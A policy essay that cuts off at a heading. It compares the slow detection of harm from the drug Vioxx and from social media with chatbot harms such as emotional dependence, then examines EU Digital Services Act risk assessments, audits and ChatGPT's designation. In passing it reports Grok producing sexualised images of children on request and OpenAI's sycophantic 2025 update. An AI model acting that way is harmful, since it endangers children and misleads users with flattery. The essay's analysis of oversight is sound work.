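In June 2000 the FDA received the results of VIGOR, a trial designed mainly to study stomach ulcers. About 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. In September 2001, according to CBS News, the FDA warned Merck for playing down the findings in its advertising. The FDA added the findings to the drug's label in April 2002.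 Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a trial against a placebo found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who had taken it for over 18 months.

Vioxx was on sale for 13 months before the FDA had the VIGOR results and for another 51 months afterwards, so most of the delay came after the data arrived. Some of that later delay reflected real doubt, because VIGOR had no placebo group and could not show whether Vioxx was harmful or naproxen was protective. But David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, also blamed the agency. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004), he told a Senate committee that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. His own study of the drug took nearly three years, and he said that managers then pressed him to change its conclusions. This is one participant's account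 of a bitter dispute.

Nobody knows precisely how many people Vioxx harmed. Graham's study estimated nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, while the risks measured in Merck's two trials implied 88,000 to 139,000. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) mentions a possible 1.3 million extra events worldwide. That figure comes from multiplying more than 80 million patients by the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in the placebo trial. It is probably much too high, because many patients took the drug for less time than those in the trial.

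Doctors' reports were a poor way to detect the harm from Vioxx. *The Tell-Tale Heart* points out that heart attacks are so common that a doctor whose patient had one was very unlikely to suspect the drug. Moslemzadeh and colleagues therefore checked whether health records could have revealed the risk sooner. They studied 3,218 British Vioxx users who had had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. For almost all of them, the researchers compared use of the drug in the three months before the event with the same person's use in earlier periods, which cancels out lasting differences between people, such as sex or genes. This method showed a raised risk in data from the first two years of sale, while a more conventional comparison with other Vioxx users needed three years of data.

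The researchers knew which drug and which illnesses to examine, whereas a system that searched thousands of drug and illness combinations would raise many false alarms. Even with this advantage, the records would not have given a signal until May 2001, almost a year after VIGOR. The records could have settled the argument about naproxen three years before the withdrawal, but only if the FDA had been willing to act on them.

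Faster detection has not reliably led to faster action on other medicines either. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) reviewed medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. For those launched after 1960, the median time was four years from launch to the first report of harm, and three years from that report to the first withdrawal. Medicines whose harms were reported sooner after launch were not withdrawn any faster once reported. The review covers only medicines that were eventually withdrawn, so it leaves out harms that nobody noticed or acted on.

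Like a chatbot that causes dependence, Vioxx slightly raised the risk of a common problem among millions of people, but it was easier to study in most other ways. Heart attacks and prescriptions have dates and appear in medical records, and the drug stayed the same for five years. The method that worked fastest for Vioxx would be a poor choice for chatbot dependence, which develops slowly. It suits sudden illnesses and occasional use, and Moslemzadeh and colleagues warn that it overstates the risk when use is rising, as it would be for a fast-growing chatbot.

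### The dispute over social media

Researchers have studied social media for about two decades and still disagree about whether it harms adolescents' mental health. After Babel's *The Many Lines of Evidence That Social Media is Not Safe* argues that it does. The essay relies partly on trials in which participants, mostly students and other young adults, cut down on social media or quit. In the two largest reviews of these trials, depression symptoms fell by about 0.2 standard deviations and anxiety symptoms by slightly less than 0.3. Members of the essayists' research group helped write one of the reviews. The participants also knew they had cut down or quit, so their expectations may have affected their answers.

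Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) take the opposite side in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*. They cite a US National Academies report that concluded that published research does not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Many studies rely on self-reported screen time, and low mood is probably both a cause and a result of greater use. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or no effects.

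Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large effect. If dependence or depression scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations raises the share of people above a cut-off from 1.0% to about 1.7%, or almost 70,000 more people in a population of 10 million. An effect of this size would matter greatly if it lasted, but trials of a few weeks cannot show whether it does.

Governments have acted without waiting for an answer. Australia restricted social media for under-16s in December 2025. Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026) reports that a study in the *British Medical Journal* found no significant effect on adolescents' use in the early months. The article also reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion and change its products to settle claims that it had deliberately made them addictive.

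The Australian law's effects will be hard to measure because it applied to the whole country at once, which left no similar group of Australian teenagers for comparison. According to Thinkable Review's *The Kids Are All Right Online*, an opinion piece critical of the law, distress among young Australians had been falling sharply since 2022. If it continues to fall, simply comparing the years before and after the law would wrongly attribute the whole improvement to the law. A government that restricts a chatbot could avoid this problem by introducing the restriction in different regions at different times.

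People choose how much to use chatbots, as they do with social media, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. But chatbots should be easier to study with experiments because people usually use them alone. A teenager who quits a social network loses contact with friends who stay, so the effect of one person quitting differs from the effect of everyone quitting. Chatbot developers can randomly assign users to different versions without cutting anyone off from friends. The dispute over social media lasted partly because researchers had to rely on data collected for other purposes, a problem chatbot developers can still avoid.

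### Evidence about models that no longer exist

AI developers replace models within months, whereas a drug keeps the same formula for years. In a *Science* paper summarised by the University of Cambridge, Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias warn that research on digital products can be out of date before it is finished.

Suppose the invented chatbot's developer releases a new version every three months. The version that raised the rate of harm causes 2,500 extra cases before the developer retires it. Nine months later, analysts establish what it did, and an order to withdraw it would take effect 22 months after its retirement. The order would prevent no harm unless later versions had inherited the problem.

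Later versions of a model might well inherit a harmful behaviour, for example if the developer trains every version to win users' approval. If each update has a 10% chance of removing the behaviour by accident, the chance that it remains after eight updates is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The regulator would then need to run a quick test of the current version's replies before ordering a change. If the behaviour has gone, testers can still use the old evidence to decide what to look for in future versions.

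This problem arises partly from monitoring the model instead of the product. The *model* is the trained system that writes the replies. The *product* is the service people use, which also includes its memory of past conversations, its reminders, its age limits and the instructions its developer gives the model. Users may keep the same product for years while its model changes many times, and their dependence builds up over the whole period.

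A regulator should therefore measure outcomes in people across the whole product, and the behaviour of each model separately. The developer would keep a dated record of every change, so that analysts could see which updates came before a rise in harm. An order that applies to the product, such as a limit on use by minors, would remain in force when the developer replaced the model.

Monitoring the product can miss a harm that only one model causes. If the harmful version is in use for three months and its successors are harmless, the yearly rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.025%. Detecting that increase would take about 2.5 million users in each group. Tests of each model's replies are more likely to find such a brief problem.

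### Three ways to limit harm during the delay

*Early indicators* are measurements that change before the harm itself does. For emotional dependence, they might include failed attempts to cut down or a fall in time spent with friends. If an indicator shortened the wait for data from six months to one, it would prevent about 4,200 cases. But the indicator may not predict the harm. *Educating Health Professionals about Drug and Device Promotion* describes a marketing campaign that, before any trial had measured heart disease, convinced doctors that hormone-replacement therapy prevented it. A regulator can check whether past changes in an indicator were followed by changes in dependence. Frequent updates provide more comparisons, but a new product has no such history.

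Developers can also *register outcomes before release* by publishing the study design and the result that would count as harm. This would shorten the analysis and reduce later arguments about the result. If Merck and the FDA had agreed before VIGOR that an excess of heart attacks would lead to an immediate placebo trial, they would have tested the naproxen explanation in that trial instead of waiting. But developers can only register harms that somebody has thought of. The trial that ended sales of Vioxx was meant to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel, and it revealed the danger because an independent board was also watching for other illnesses.

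A *provisional limit* reduces exposure while researchers gather evidence. If the regulator halved the number of people using the new version once the 12-month analysis was complete, it would prevent about 5,400 of the remaining 10,800 extra cases. If use was doubling each year, stopping further growth at that point would prevent about 10,600 extra cases.

The limit should depend on evidence rather than expire on a fixed date. In *Author's Reply*, Kravitz (2006) suggested a two-year ban on advertising new drugs to the public to avoid another Vioxx. Such a ban would have slowed sales when the least was known about the drug, but it would have ended in May 2001, over three years before Vioxx was withdrawn.

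Provisional limits are most useful if they require less proof than permanent ones. Graham was right that a demanding test lets more harm continue. He complained that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone was 95% certain that it was not, and compared this with refusing an umbrella when the chance of rain is 80%, although a statistical test does not give the probability that a drug is harmful. If a regulator accepted a 20% risk of wrongly limiting a harmless version, a study could detect the rise to 1.1% with about 59,000 users per group instead of 163,000. Keeping the larger groups would instead shorten the study from a year to about four months, if the harm built up evenly. A 20% false alarm rate would be intolerable for permanent bans, but it may be acceptable for a pause that ends when better data arrives.

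Orben and Matias propose something similar, which they call "minimum viable evidence". Panels of experts or members of the public would decide how much evidence justifies trying out a remedy, and the requirement would be lower if a company obstructed research. Researchers would test remedies while still studying the harm. For example, a developer could try break reminders on a random half of its users during the 12 months before the analysis is complete. This would save time later, and if the reminders reduced dependence, that result would also be evidence that heavy use had caused some of the dependence.

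### The blind spot of tests before release

None of these measures eliminates the delay, but tests before release are also bad at finding slow harm. This weakens the case for thresholds that require developers to prove a chatbot safe before releasing it. The FDA approved Vioxx after reviewing data on thousands of patients. Even the later placebo trial showed no increased risk during its first 18 months, so a one-year trial of the same kind would have missed the risk.

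A trial long enough to detect the hypothetical chatbot's extra harm would probably end after the developer had replaced the model. Approval can also slow correction. Graham said that the FDA office that had approved a drug was usually the greatest obstacle to acting against it, because doing so meant admitting a mistake. A government that uses both approval and monitoring should therefore let a separate office order corrections.

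Releasing to a small group first limits the harm done during a delay that neither tests nor monitoring can remove. If only 100,000 randomly chosen users have the new version, a 25-month delay leads to about 208 extra cases instead of 20,800. But the delay continues indefinitely if nobody is looking for the harm. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring after release.

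## The yearly risk assessment under the EU Digital Services Act and the AI services it covers

A developer that doesn't look for slow harms can remain unaware of them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires the largest online platforms and search engines in the EU to look for certain risks every year, reduce the risks they find, and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance. From January 2027 these duties will apply to ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot they cover. Most other AI services are too small to qualify or are not a type of service the law covers.

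### From 45 million users to a public report

The duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population (Article 33). Search engines must publish their average user numbers at least every six months, as Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains, and the European Commission relies on these figures. The Commission can *designate* a service that reaches the threshold, which places it under the stricter rules. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the cycle then runs as follows.

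1. By the day the duties begin, and at least once a year after that, the company assesses the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service (Article 34).
2. It takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks (Article 35). A chatbot developer might set age limits, add break reminders or retrain its model.
3. At least once a year, an independent organisation audits the company's compliance and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" (Article 37).
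4. On request, the company gives data to regulators and approved researchers (Article 40).
5. Within three months of receiving the audit report, the company publishes it with the risk assessment, the measures taken and its reply to the auditor (Article 42).

A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Search Engine Journal. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

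Unless the audit opinion is simply "positive", the auditor must recommend improvements, and the company has one month to report how it will make them. It may reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes what it has done instead. The company must also have a compliance department whose head reports directly to top management (Article 41). The head can warn management about a risk but has no veto over a release under that article.

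Article 40 partly remedies outside researchers' lack of data. To study ChatGPT, they would apply to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's main European company is in Ireland. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the project, it asks OpenAI for the data. OpenAI then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, and may do so only if it lacks the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

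The exception for missing data is important for diffuse harms. Researchers could ask for session lengths or A/B test results. But if a company has never asked its users about dependence, it has no answers to hand over, and Article 40 does not require it to run a survey. Few researchers have used the procedure successfully so far. According to PPC Land (2026), Germany's national regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and applicants had withdrawn six of them.

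The public also has to wait for the reports. According to the European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports*, the first audit report is due a year after the duties begin, and a company need not publish its first-year risk assessment. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and their first compulsory public reports were due by the end of November 2024, 19 months later, according to DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* (2024).

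### Which diffuse harms fit the risk categories

Article 34 lists four groups of systemic risk, which *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes as broad and ambiguous. The table matches them with diffuse harms from chatbots.

| Risk category | Diffuse harms that fit | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Few | A chatbot can make a user dependent without writing anything illegal |
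| Fundamental rights, including children's rights, media pluralism and consumer protection | Fewer readers for news sites, and lost learning among pupils | Media pluralism fits well, but learning only by a broad reading of children's rights |
| Civic discourse, elections and public security | Gradual shifts in opinion | Well, even if no single reply is false |
| Public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being | Emotional dependence and worsening delusions | Well, because the category names mental well-being |

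Persuasion and emotional dependence therefore both fit within the risks this law lists, although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for either. Job displacement and the loss of adults' skills do not clearly fit. A company could still include them, since Article 34 covers "any systemic risks" and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that the list is not exhaustive. But a company that left them out could argue that the law did not explicitly require their inclusion.

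The DSA requires companies to consider how severe and how probable a risk is, but it sets no numerical threshold at which a risk becomes systemic. If a service with 45 million users raised the share of them harmed each year from 1.0% to 1.1%, it would cause 45,000 extra annual cases. Companies might differ on whether to call this a serious risk to mental health or a change of a tenth of a percentage point. Hacker and colleagues report a common criticism that, without a core definition, the meaning of systemic risk is open to political pressure and negotiation with the companies.

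### Assessment before a new feature

A yearly assessment alone would be too slow for models that stay in use for only a few months. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act therefore also requires an assessment before a company deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks it has identified. The provider of a designated chatbot would almost certainly have to assess a companion mode for teenagers before launching it.

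This means the law applies partly before release, but it is much weaker than a pre-deployment threshold. The company first judges for itself whether a feature is likely to have a critical impact. It does not need permission to launch, and no test result automatically blocks the launch. Once its report is complete, the company must send it to the Commission and the national regulator without undue delay, so officials at least have something to investigate if the feature causes harm.

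It is less clear whether a new version of a model counts as a functionality. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 changed how the chatbot responded to hundreds of millions of people without adding a button or menu. If "functionality" means only a new feature, a company could wait until the yearly report to assess a similar change. It would make more sense to judge a change by its likely effect on users, and the Commission could say so in guidance.

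Even under that broader reading, the duty concerns only critical effects on risks that the company has already identified. A company that overlooked dependence in its yearly assessment might therefore see no reason to assess a feature that made dependence worse. This is similar to Croy's objection to Collingridge that deciding what to monitor requires some prediction.

ChatGPT began showing advertisements to some European users in August 2026, a few months before OpenAI's new duties begin, so OpenAI did not have to assess the advertisements in advance under this rule. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in its risk assessment and publish an archive of the advertisements.

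### The designation of ChatGPT

On 22 October 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. This was 2.7 times the threshold. The Commission said it was assessing the figure, and Agence Europe later reported that it aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026. On 21 April, *European Commission Moving to Classify ChatGPT as ‘Very Large Online Search Engine’* (Chandler, 2026) relayed a German newspaper's report that the decision was days away, but it took another four months.

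The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. By then OpenAI's reported figure had risen to 159.1 million, averaged over the six months to 31 March. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the compliance deadline as January 2027, though some press reports put it at the end of December. The later dates in the table follow from the rules on audits and publication, but OpenAI may publish sooner.

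| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | OpenAI reports more than 45 million EU users of ChatGPT search |
| 31 August 2026 | The Commission designates ChatGPT |
| January 2027 | The duties begin and the first risk assessment is due |
| About January 2028 | The first audit report is due |
| About April 2028 | OpenAI must have published an audit report and a risk assessment |

More than 14 months will pass between the first report that the threshold was crossed and the date by which the company must first assess risks. If a service with 45 million users raised the yearly rate of a harm among them by 0.1 percentage points at the start of such a period, about 52,500 extra cases would occur before the company had to look for them.

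Companies report user numbers as six-month averages, which can add to the delay. Suppose a service grows steadily from 30 million to 58 million monthly users in six months. It passes 45 million after about three months, but its average for the period is 44 million. Unless a regulator asks for an update, the company may not report a figure above the threshold until six months later, almost nine months after the service passed it.

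Part of the delay over ChatGPT probably came from the difficulty of fitting it into the DSA's legal categories. Legislators wrote the DSA for *intermediary services*, which carry, store or help people find information that others provide, whereas ChatGPT writes its own replies. The law defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The European Commission reasoned that ChatGPT responds to prompts in several ways, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

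Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for this outcome in February, on the grounds that the law should look at what a service does, even if it writes an answer instead of listing links. Joan Barata, an expert on platform regulation quoted by Tech Policy Press, had objected that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. He wanted the law to distinguish tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborate answers, even when those answers are based on a search.

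The words "in any format" support the Commission's position when ChatGPT searches the web, but not when it replies without searching.

### Whether ordinary chat is covered

A user who talks to ChatGPT about a divorce every night may never need a web search. If the duties cover only search, OpenAI could assess how ChatGPT chooses news sources and ignore the conversations most likely to create emotional dependence.

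Some evidence supports the narrow reading. PYMNTS reports that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the company's published EU figures count only people who use ChatGPT for search, so the Commission based the designation on those users. The Commission has also designated parts of other services. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp because of Channels, the feature for broadcasting messages to followers.

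But Article 34 requires companies to assess a service "and its related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think that ordinary chat could count as a related system. They add that the designation does not seem to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions. In its announcement, the Commission names ChatGPT as a whole, includes users' mental well-being among the risks, and says it has the power to investigate "any related system" where applicable.

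The broad reading is also easier to apply, because a single conversation can contain both kinds of request. Suppose the user who is going through a divorce asks for therapists nearby, and ChatGPT searches the web. A rule that covered that reply but not the hundred before it would split the conversation at a point unrelated to the harm. Article 34 also includes risks from the *use* of a service, and people use ChatGPT search inside a chat. These arguments make the broad reading more convincing, but as of early September 2026, neither the Commission nor a court had settled the question. OpenAI could also contest the designation, as Amazon and Zalando did with theirs.

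Including ordinary chat would make it harder to choose remedies. A search engine can lower a harmful site in its results, but a chatbot developer has to decide what the chatbot may say to an unhappy person. In The Insider's *OpenAI способна настроить ChatGPT в соответствии с требованиями ЕС*, Christoph Schmon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the designation uncharted territory. He expects protecting minors may be a priority and hopes it will not involve intrusive age checks. He also warns that badly chosen changes could restrict freedom of expression and access to information.

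### How the duties fit with the AI Act

The EU AI Act also regulates systemic risk, but it focuses on the model rather than the service. Hacker and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a general-purpose model is capable enough for the strictest duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The DSA's strictest rules depend on how many users a service has. A very capable model with few users can therefore fall under only the AI Act's strictest rules, while a modest model inside a popular search engine can fall under only the DSA's. The model behind ChatGPT can fall under both.

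Counting users makes more sense for diffuse harms, because the total harm grows with the number of users. Hacker and colleagues likewise argue that the DSA identifies systemic risk better. They see no reason why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models.

A company may have to assess similar risks under both the AI Act and the DSA. OpenAI follows the AI Act's code of practice in assessing whether someone could use a model for harmful manipulation, and the DSA will also require it to assess whether ChatGPT affects elections and public debate, even if nobody is misusing it. Lena-Maria Boswald of Interface, a German think tank, says in Gulf News' *ChatGPT classified as a search engine as EU tightens oversight* that OpenAI already has risk-management duties under the AI Act, "but the DSA could widen the scope". According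 to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, the two sets of duties "do not map neatly" onto each other and may conflict.

Recital 118 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory introduction, offers a partial solution. When a company builds a model into a service designated under the DSA, regulators should presume that the company has met the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This could sensibly divide the risks, with pathogens under the AI Act and emotional dependence under the DSA, but only if the DSA assessment includes ordinary chat. Otherwise OpenAI might tell the AI Act authority that dependence falls under the DSA, and tell the DSA authority that it falls outside the designated search service.

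### AI features inside designated services

Some AI features came under the DSA's strictest rules without a new designation because their makers added them to services that were already covered. Before ChatGPT, the only designated very large online search engines were Google Search, with 364 million reported monthly users in the EU, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million. Google's AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries shown with ordinary search results, are part of Google Search, so Google has to consider them in its risk assessment. Google also had to assess them before launch if they were likely to have a critical effect on a risk.

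AI Overviews may cause a diffuse harm of their own. A reader who gets an answer from a summary instead of a newspaper's website loses nothing, but if millions do the same, the newspaper may lose much of its income. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using Article 40 to investigate whether the summaries threaten media pluralism by diverting clicks from news sites. They expect the same question to arise about how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources, and approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data too.

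The Commission opened an investigation into Grok, a chatbot that is part of the social network X, in January 2026, seven months before it designated ChatGPT. A company that adds a chatbot to a designated service may therefore face these duties sooner than one that offers a similar chatbot as a separate service. For example, the owner of a social network with 100 million EU users probably has to assess an AI companion before adding it to the network, while a new company could offer the same companion to 40 million people without any such duty.

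### AI services outside the duties

The threshold excludes small services, even if they are dangerous for each user. The invented chatbot, with 10 million users, would have less than a quarter of the required number even if they all lived in the EU, so nobody would have to assess its new version, which harms 10,000 more users a year. A companion app with 2 million users, 5% of whom became dependent each year, would cause 100,000 cases a year, as many as the chatbot's old version. Ten such apps could together cause a million cases a year with fewer than half the users needed for a single designation.

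Some companion apps would probably remain exempt from the yearly assessment however large they became. To be an *online platform*, a service must store information from its users and spread it to the public at their request. A private conversation with an invented friend publishes nothing and does not search the web, so it fits neither of the law's main categories, online platforms and search engines. An app that let users publish their own characters for others to talk to would be more likely to qualify as a platform. This is an odd result, because the private conversation is the main source of risk for emotional dependence.

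Business tools can fall outside these duties for a different reason. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* points out that a company does not take on OpenAI's status merely by using ChatGPT or building a product on OpenAI's models. If a firm sells a counselling chatbot based on one of those models, the chatbot must qualify on its own, and it will usually be too small. OpenAI may require safeguards in its contracts with such firms, but the public would not receive a risk assessment of the chatbot. An essay-writing tool that a school installs for its pupils would probably be outside these duties too.

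Other large assistants with web search could follow ChatGPT if they reach 45 million EU users. The Commission may also end a designation if a service stays below that threshold for a year, as it did in May 2025 for Stripchat, an adult video site. A chatbot that lost its casual users but kept its most dependent ones could leave the regime in the same way, although its remaining users would be at greater risk than before.

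Lawsuits may put some pressure on services the DSA doesn't cover. *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* cites research suggesting that US court cases over child suicides and chatbot use, along with state laws, may have contributed to recent safety changes by AI companies. But lawsuits are a poor substitute for a yearly assessment when no individual can prove the harm.

The DSA is hardest to apply to open models, because once people run a model on their own computers, there is no service for the Commission to designate. A website that distributes the weights may be a platform under the DSA, but its duties would cover the files it hosts, not what people do with them. An assessment of dependence on an open model would have to come from its developer before release or from surveys of the public afterwards, and the DSA requires neither.

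## Judging whether platform risk assessments and audits work

In late 2024 and again in late 2025, the largest platforms published the risk assessments and audits that the DSA requires. So far these reports contain long lists of safety measures and very little evidence about what happens to users. ChatGPT's reports will follow the same rules.

### The first two rounds

Nineteen services published audits in the first round, and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 in the second. KPMG, an accounting firm, carries out some of these audits, so it is partly describing its own work.

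Auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion, although they judged 79% of the individual duties positively, 15% positively with comments and only 6% negatively. The most common failure, which had little to do with diffuse harm, was in telling people promptly what had happened to content they reported; 43% of services did badly at this. X, the social network, received a negative overall opinion because the European Commission had so many open investigations into it, even though it received no negative opinion on any single duty. Only Stripchat, the adult video site, received a fully positive overall opinion.

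The opinions on systemic risk are more informative. The table gives the share of services that received each opinion in the second round.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess the risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider what influences them, such as recommendation systems | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
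| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were most satisfied with platforms' compliance on the duty that is easiest to check. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 audits from the first round and found that auditors mostly confined themselves to procedure, checking whether a platform had documented its process and linked each risk to some measure against it. At least three auditors advised a platform to write clearer rules on when a new feature needs its own assessment, but avoided saying that any particular feature should have had one.

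No platform seems to have published measured evidence that its measures reduce risks to elections and public debate. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European advocacy groups Liberties and EPD, examined the second-round reports of seven services, including TikTok, YouTube and Facebook. The platforms gave no baseline, measurable outcome or comparison with what would have happened under a different measure. For example, a platform might report that it labels false claims about voting, but not whether fewer users believed them afterwards. The review covers only this kind of risk, so the reports may be better on others.

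### X's assessment of the risk to children

X's reports on child sexual abuse material show that risk reporting can go wrong even when everyone agrees the harm is serious. Vergnolle (2026) examined X's three annual risk assessments in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*.

X claimed that the spread of such material was a "low risk item". To support this, it called this a "highly adversarial area" in one of its reports but concluded that its controls were managing the risk. On protecting minors, X mostly described age checks and minors' access to the platform. These measures protect children who use X, but not children whose photographs other people upload.

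None of the three reports assessed Grok, the chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children, according to a count that Vergnolle cites. Even if this use of Grok came too late for X's third yearly report, X must also assess critical new features before launching them.

The audits did not establish whether the risk was low. In the first round, X's auditor, FTI Consulting, made useful criticisms of X's procedures. It gave negative opinions because X had not properly examined how its recommendation systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected risk. X said it had assessed the risks from data separately but never produced that assessment. In the second round, a new auditor, BDO, gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating.

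An auditor could have tested this directly with little effort by asking Grok to undress photographs of 100 consenting adult volunteers. Even if Grok complied with only 3% of such requests, the auditor would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Auditors cannot test for emotional dependence this quickly, so they have to rely much more on what the company has measured.

### Why the reports are hard to trust

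There is no agreed way to measure a systemic risk. Researchers from different disciplines can use legitimate methods and still describe the same risk in incompatible ways, and regulators have no principled way to choose between them. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, whose work Hacker and colleagues summarise, call this the "convergence problem". For a chatbot, a computer scientist might count replies that encourage dependence, a psychologist might measure loneliness, and a lawyer might ask whether the service respects children's rights. A company could pick whichever measure made its product look safest. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some platforms defined the benchmarks for their own compliance.

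Platforms also choose and pay their auditors. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission might eventually disagree with them, and then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold an opinion on any duty under investigation. The group says the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them, and asks whether platforms have already captured the audits.

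X's change of auditor is limited evidence of a problem. The DSA allows such changes, some other EU rules require them periodically, and 17 of the 19 first-round services kept their auditor. Auditors who only wanted to please their clients would probably not have given 19 negative overall opinions. The more serious problem is that auditors tend not to report findings on duties the Commission already suspects a platform of breaching. The Commission could fix this by telling auditors to publish their own findings on these duties anyway. Having a regulator choose the auditor while the platform still pays would also reduce the conflict of interest, but would require a change in the law.

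Auditors cannot check some of the claims platforms make at all. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studied audits of 19 services and found that auditors had significant trouble verifying the platforms' transparency practices. KPMG says that auditors did not consistently disclose how they tested each duty. Much of the trouble comes from how platforms word their claims. For example, X stated that its controls were managing a risk, which no observation could contradict. If X had claimed that fewer than one in a million images on its service showed child abuse, an auditor could have tested the claim by sampling images.

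### A decision tree and the official guidance

Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Click, Branch, Audit*, offer a remedy for the lack of a shared method. Their toolkit leads an assessor through a fixed series of questions:

1. Does the DSA apply to the service, and in what context do people use it?
2. Which parts make up the service, and whom does each part affect?
3. Which fundamental right could each part interfere with, and could the company justify the interference?
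4. How severe would the effects be, how many people would they reach, how long would they last, and could anyone reverse them?
5. What should the report record, so that an auditor can retrace each judgement?

The second question would have helped with X, because an assessor who listed the service's parts could hardly have left out Grok. The toolkit also treats vulnerability as a situation rather than a fixed trait. For a chatbot, the assessor would consider adolescents and also, for example, a recently divorced adult who talks every night to an assistant that remembers all their conversations.

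It could also make auditors consider small effects. EU rules for these audits use a *materiality threshold*, the size beyond which an error would reasonably affect the auditor's conclusions. If an auditor ignored anything that affected less than 1% of users, a rise in dependence from 1.0% to 1.1% of users would count as immaterial, however many users the service had. Sekwenz and colleagues want an explicit threshold for each risk and, where relevant, for people in vulnerable positions.

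The toolkit remains a proposal. Its designers developed it in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using two invented users, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. It covers fundamental rights, which the DSA lists separately from mental well-being. Its main limitation is that it organises judgements but does not supply data, so assessors could answer every question carefully and still not know how many users a chatbot had made dependent.

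There is little official guidance. In 2025 the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, and the Commission published their first overview of systemic risks. It lists common risks and the measures platforms use against them, but Liberties and EPD point out that it explicitly does not give guidance on compliance or evaluate the platforms. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* reports that later editions will cover best practices in more detail as data on effectiveness become available. This could take a long time, since the platforms hold most of the data and have not published it. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) urges the Board to examine the platforms' assessments critically and draw on independent research.

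Guidelines on protecting minors, issued in July 2025, are more specific, and KPMG expects auditors to use them as the main benchmark for that duty. The clearest official standard for risk assessment comes from a case about phone chargers and baby toys.

### What the Commission has punished

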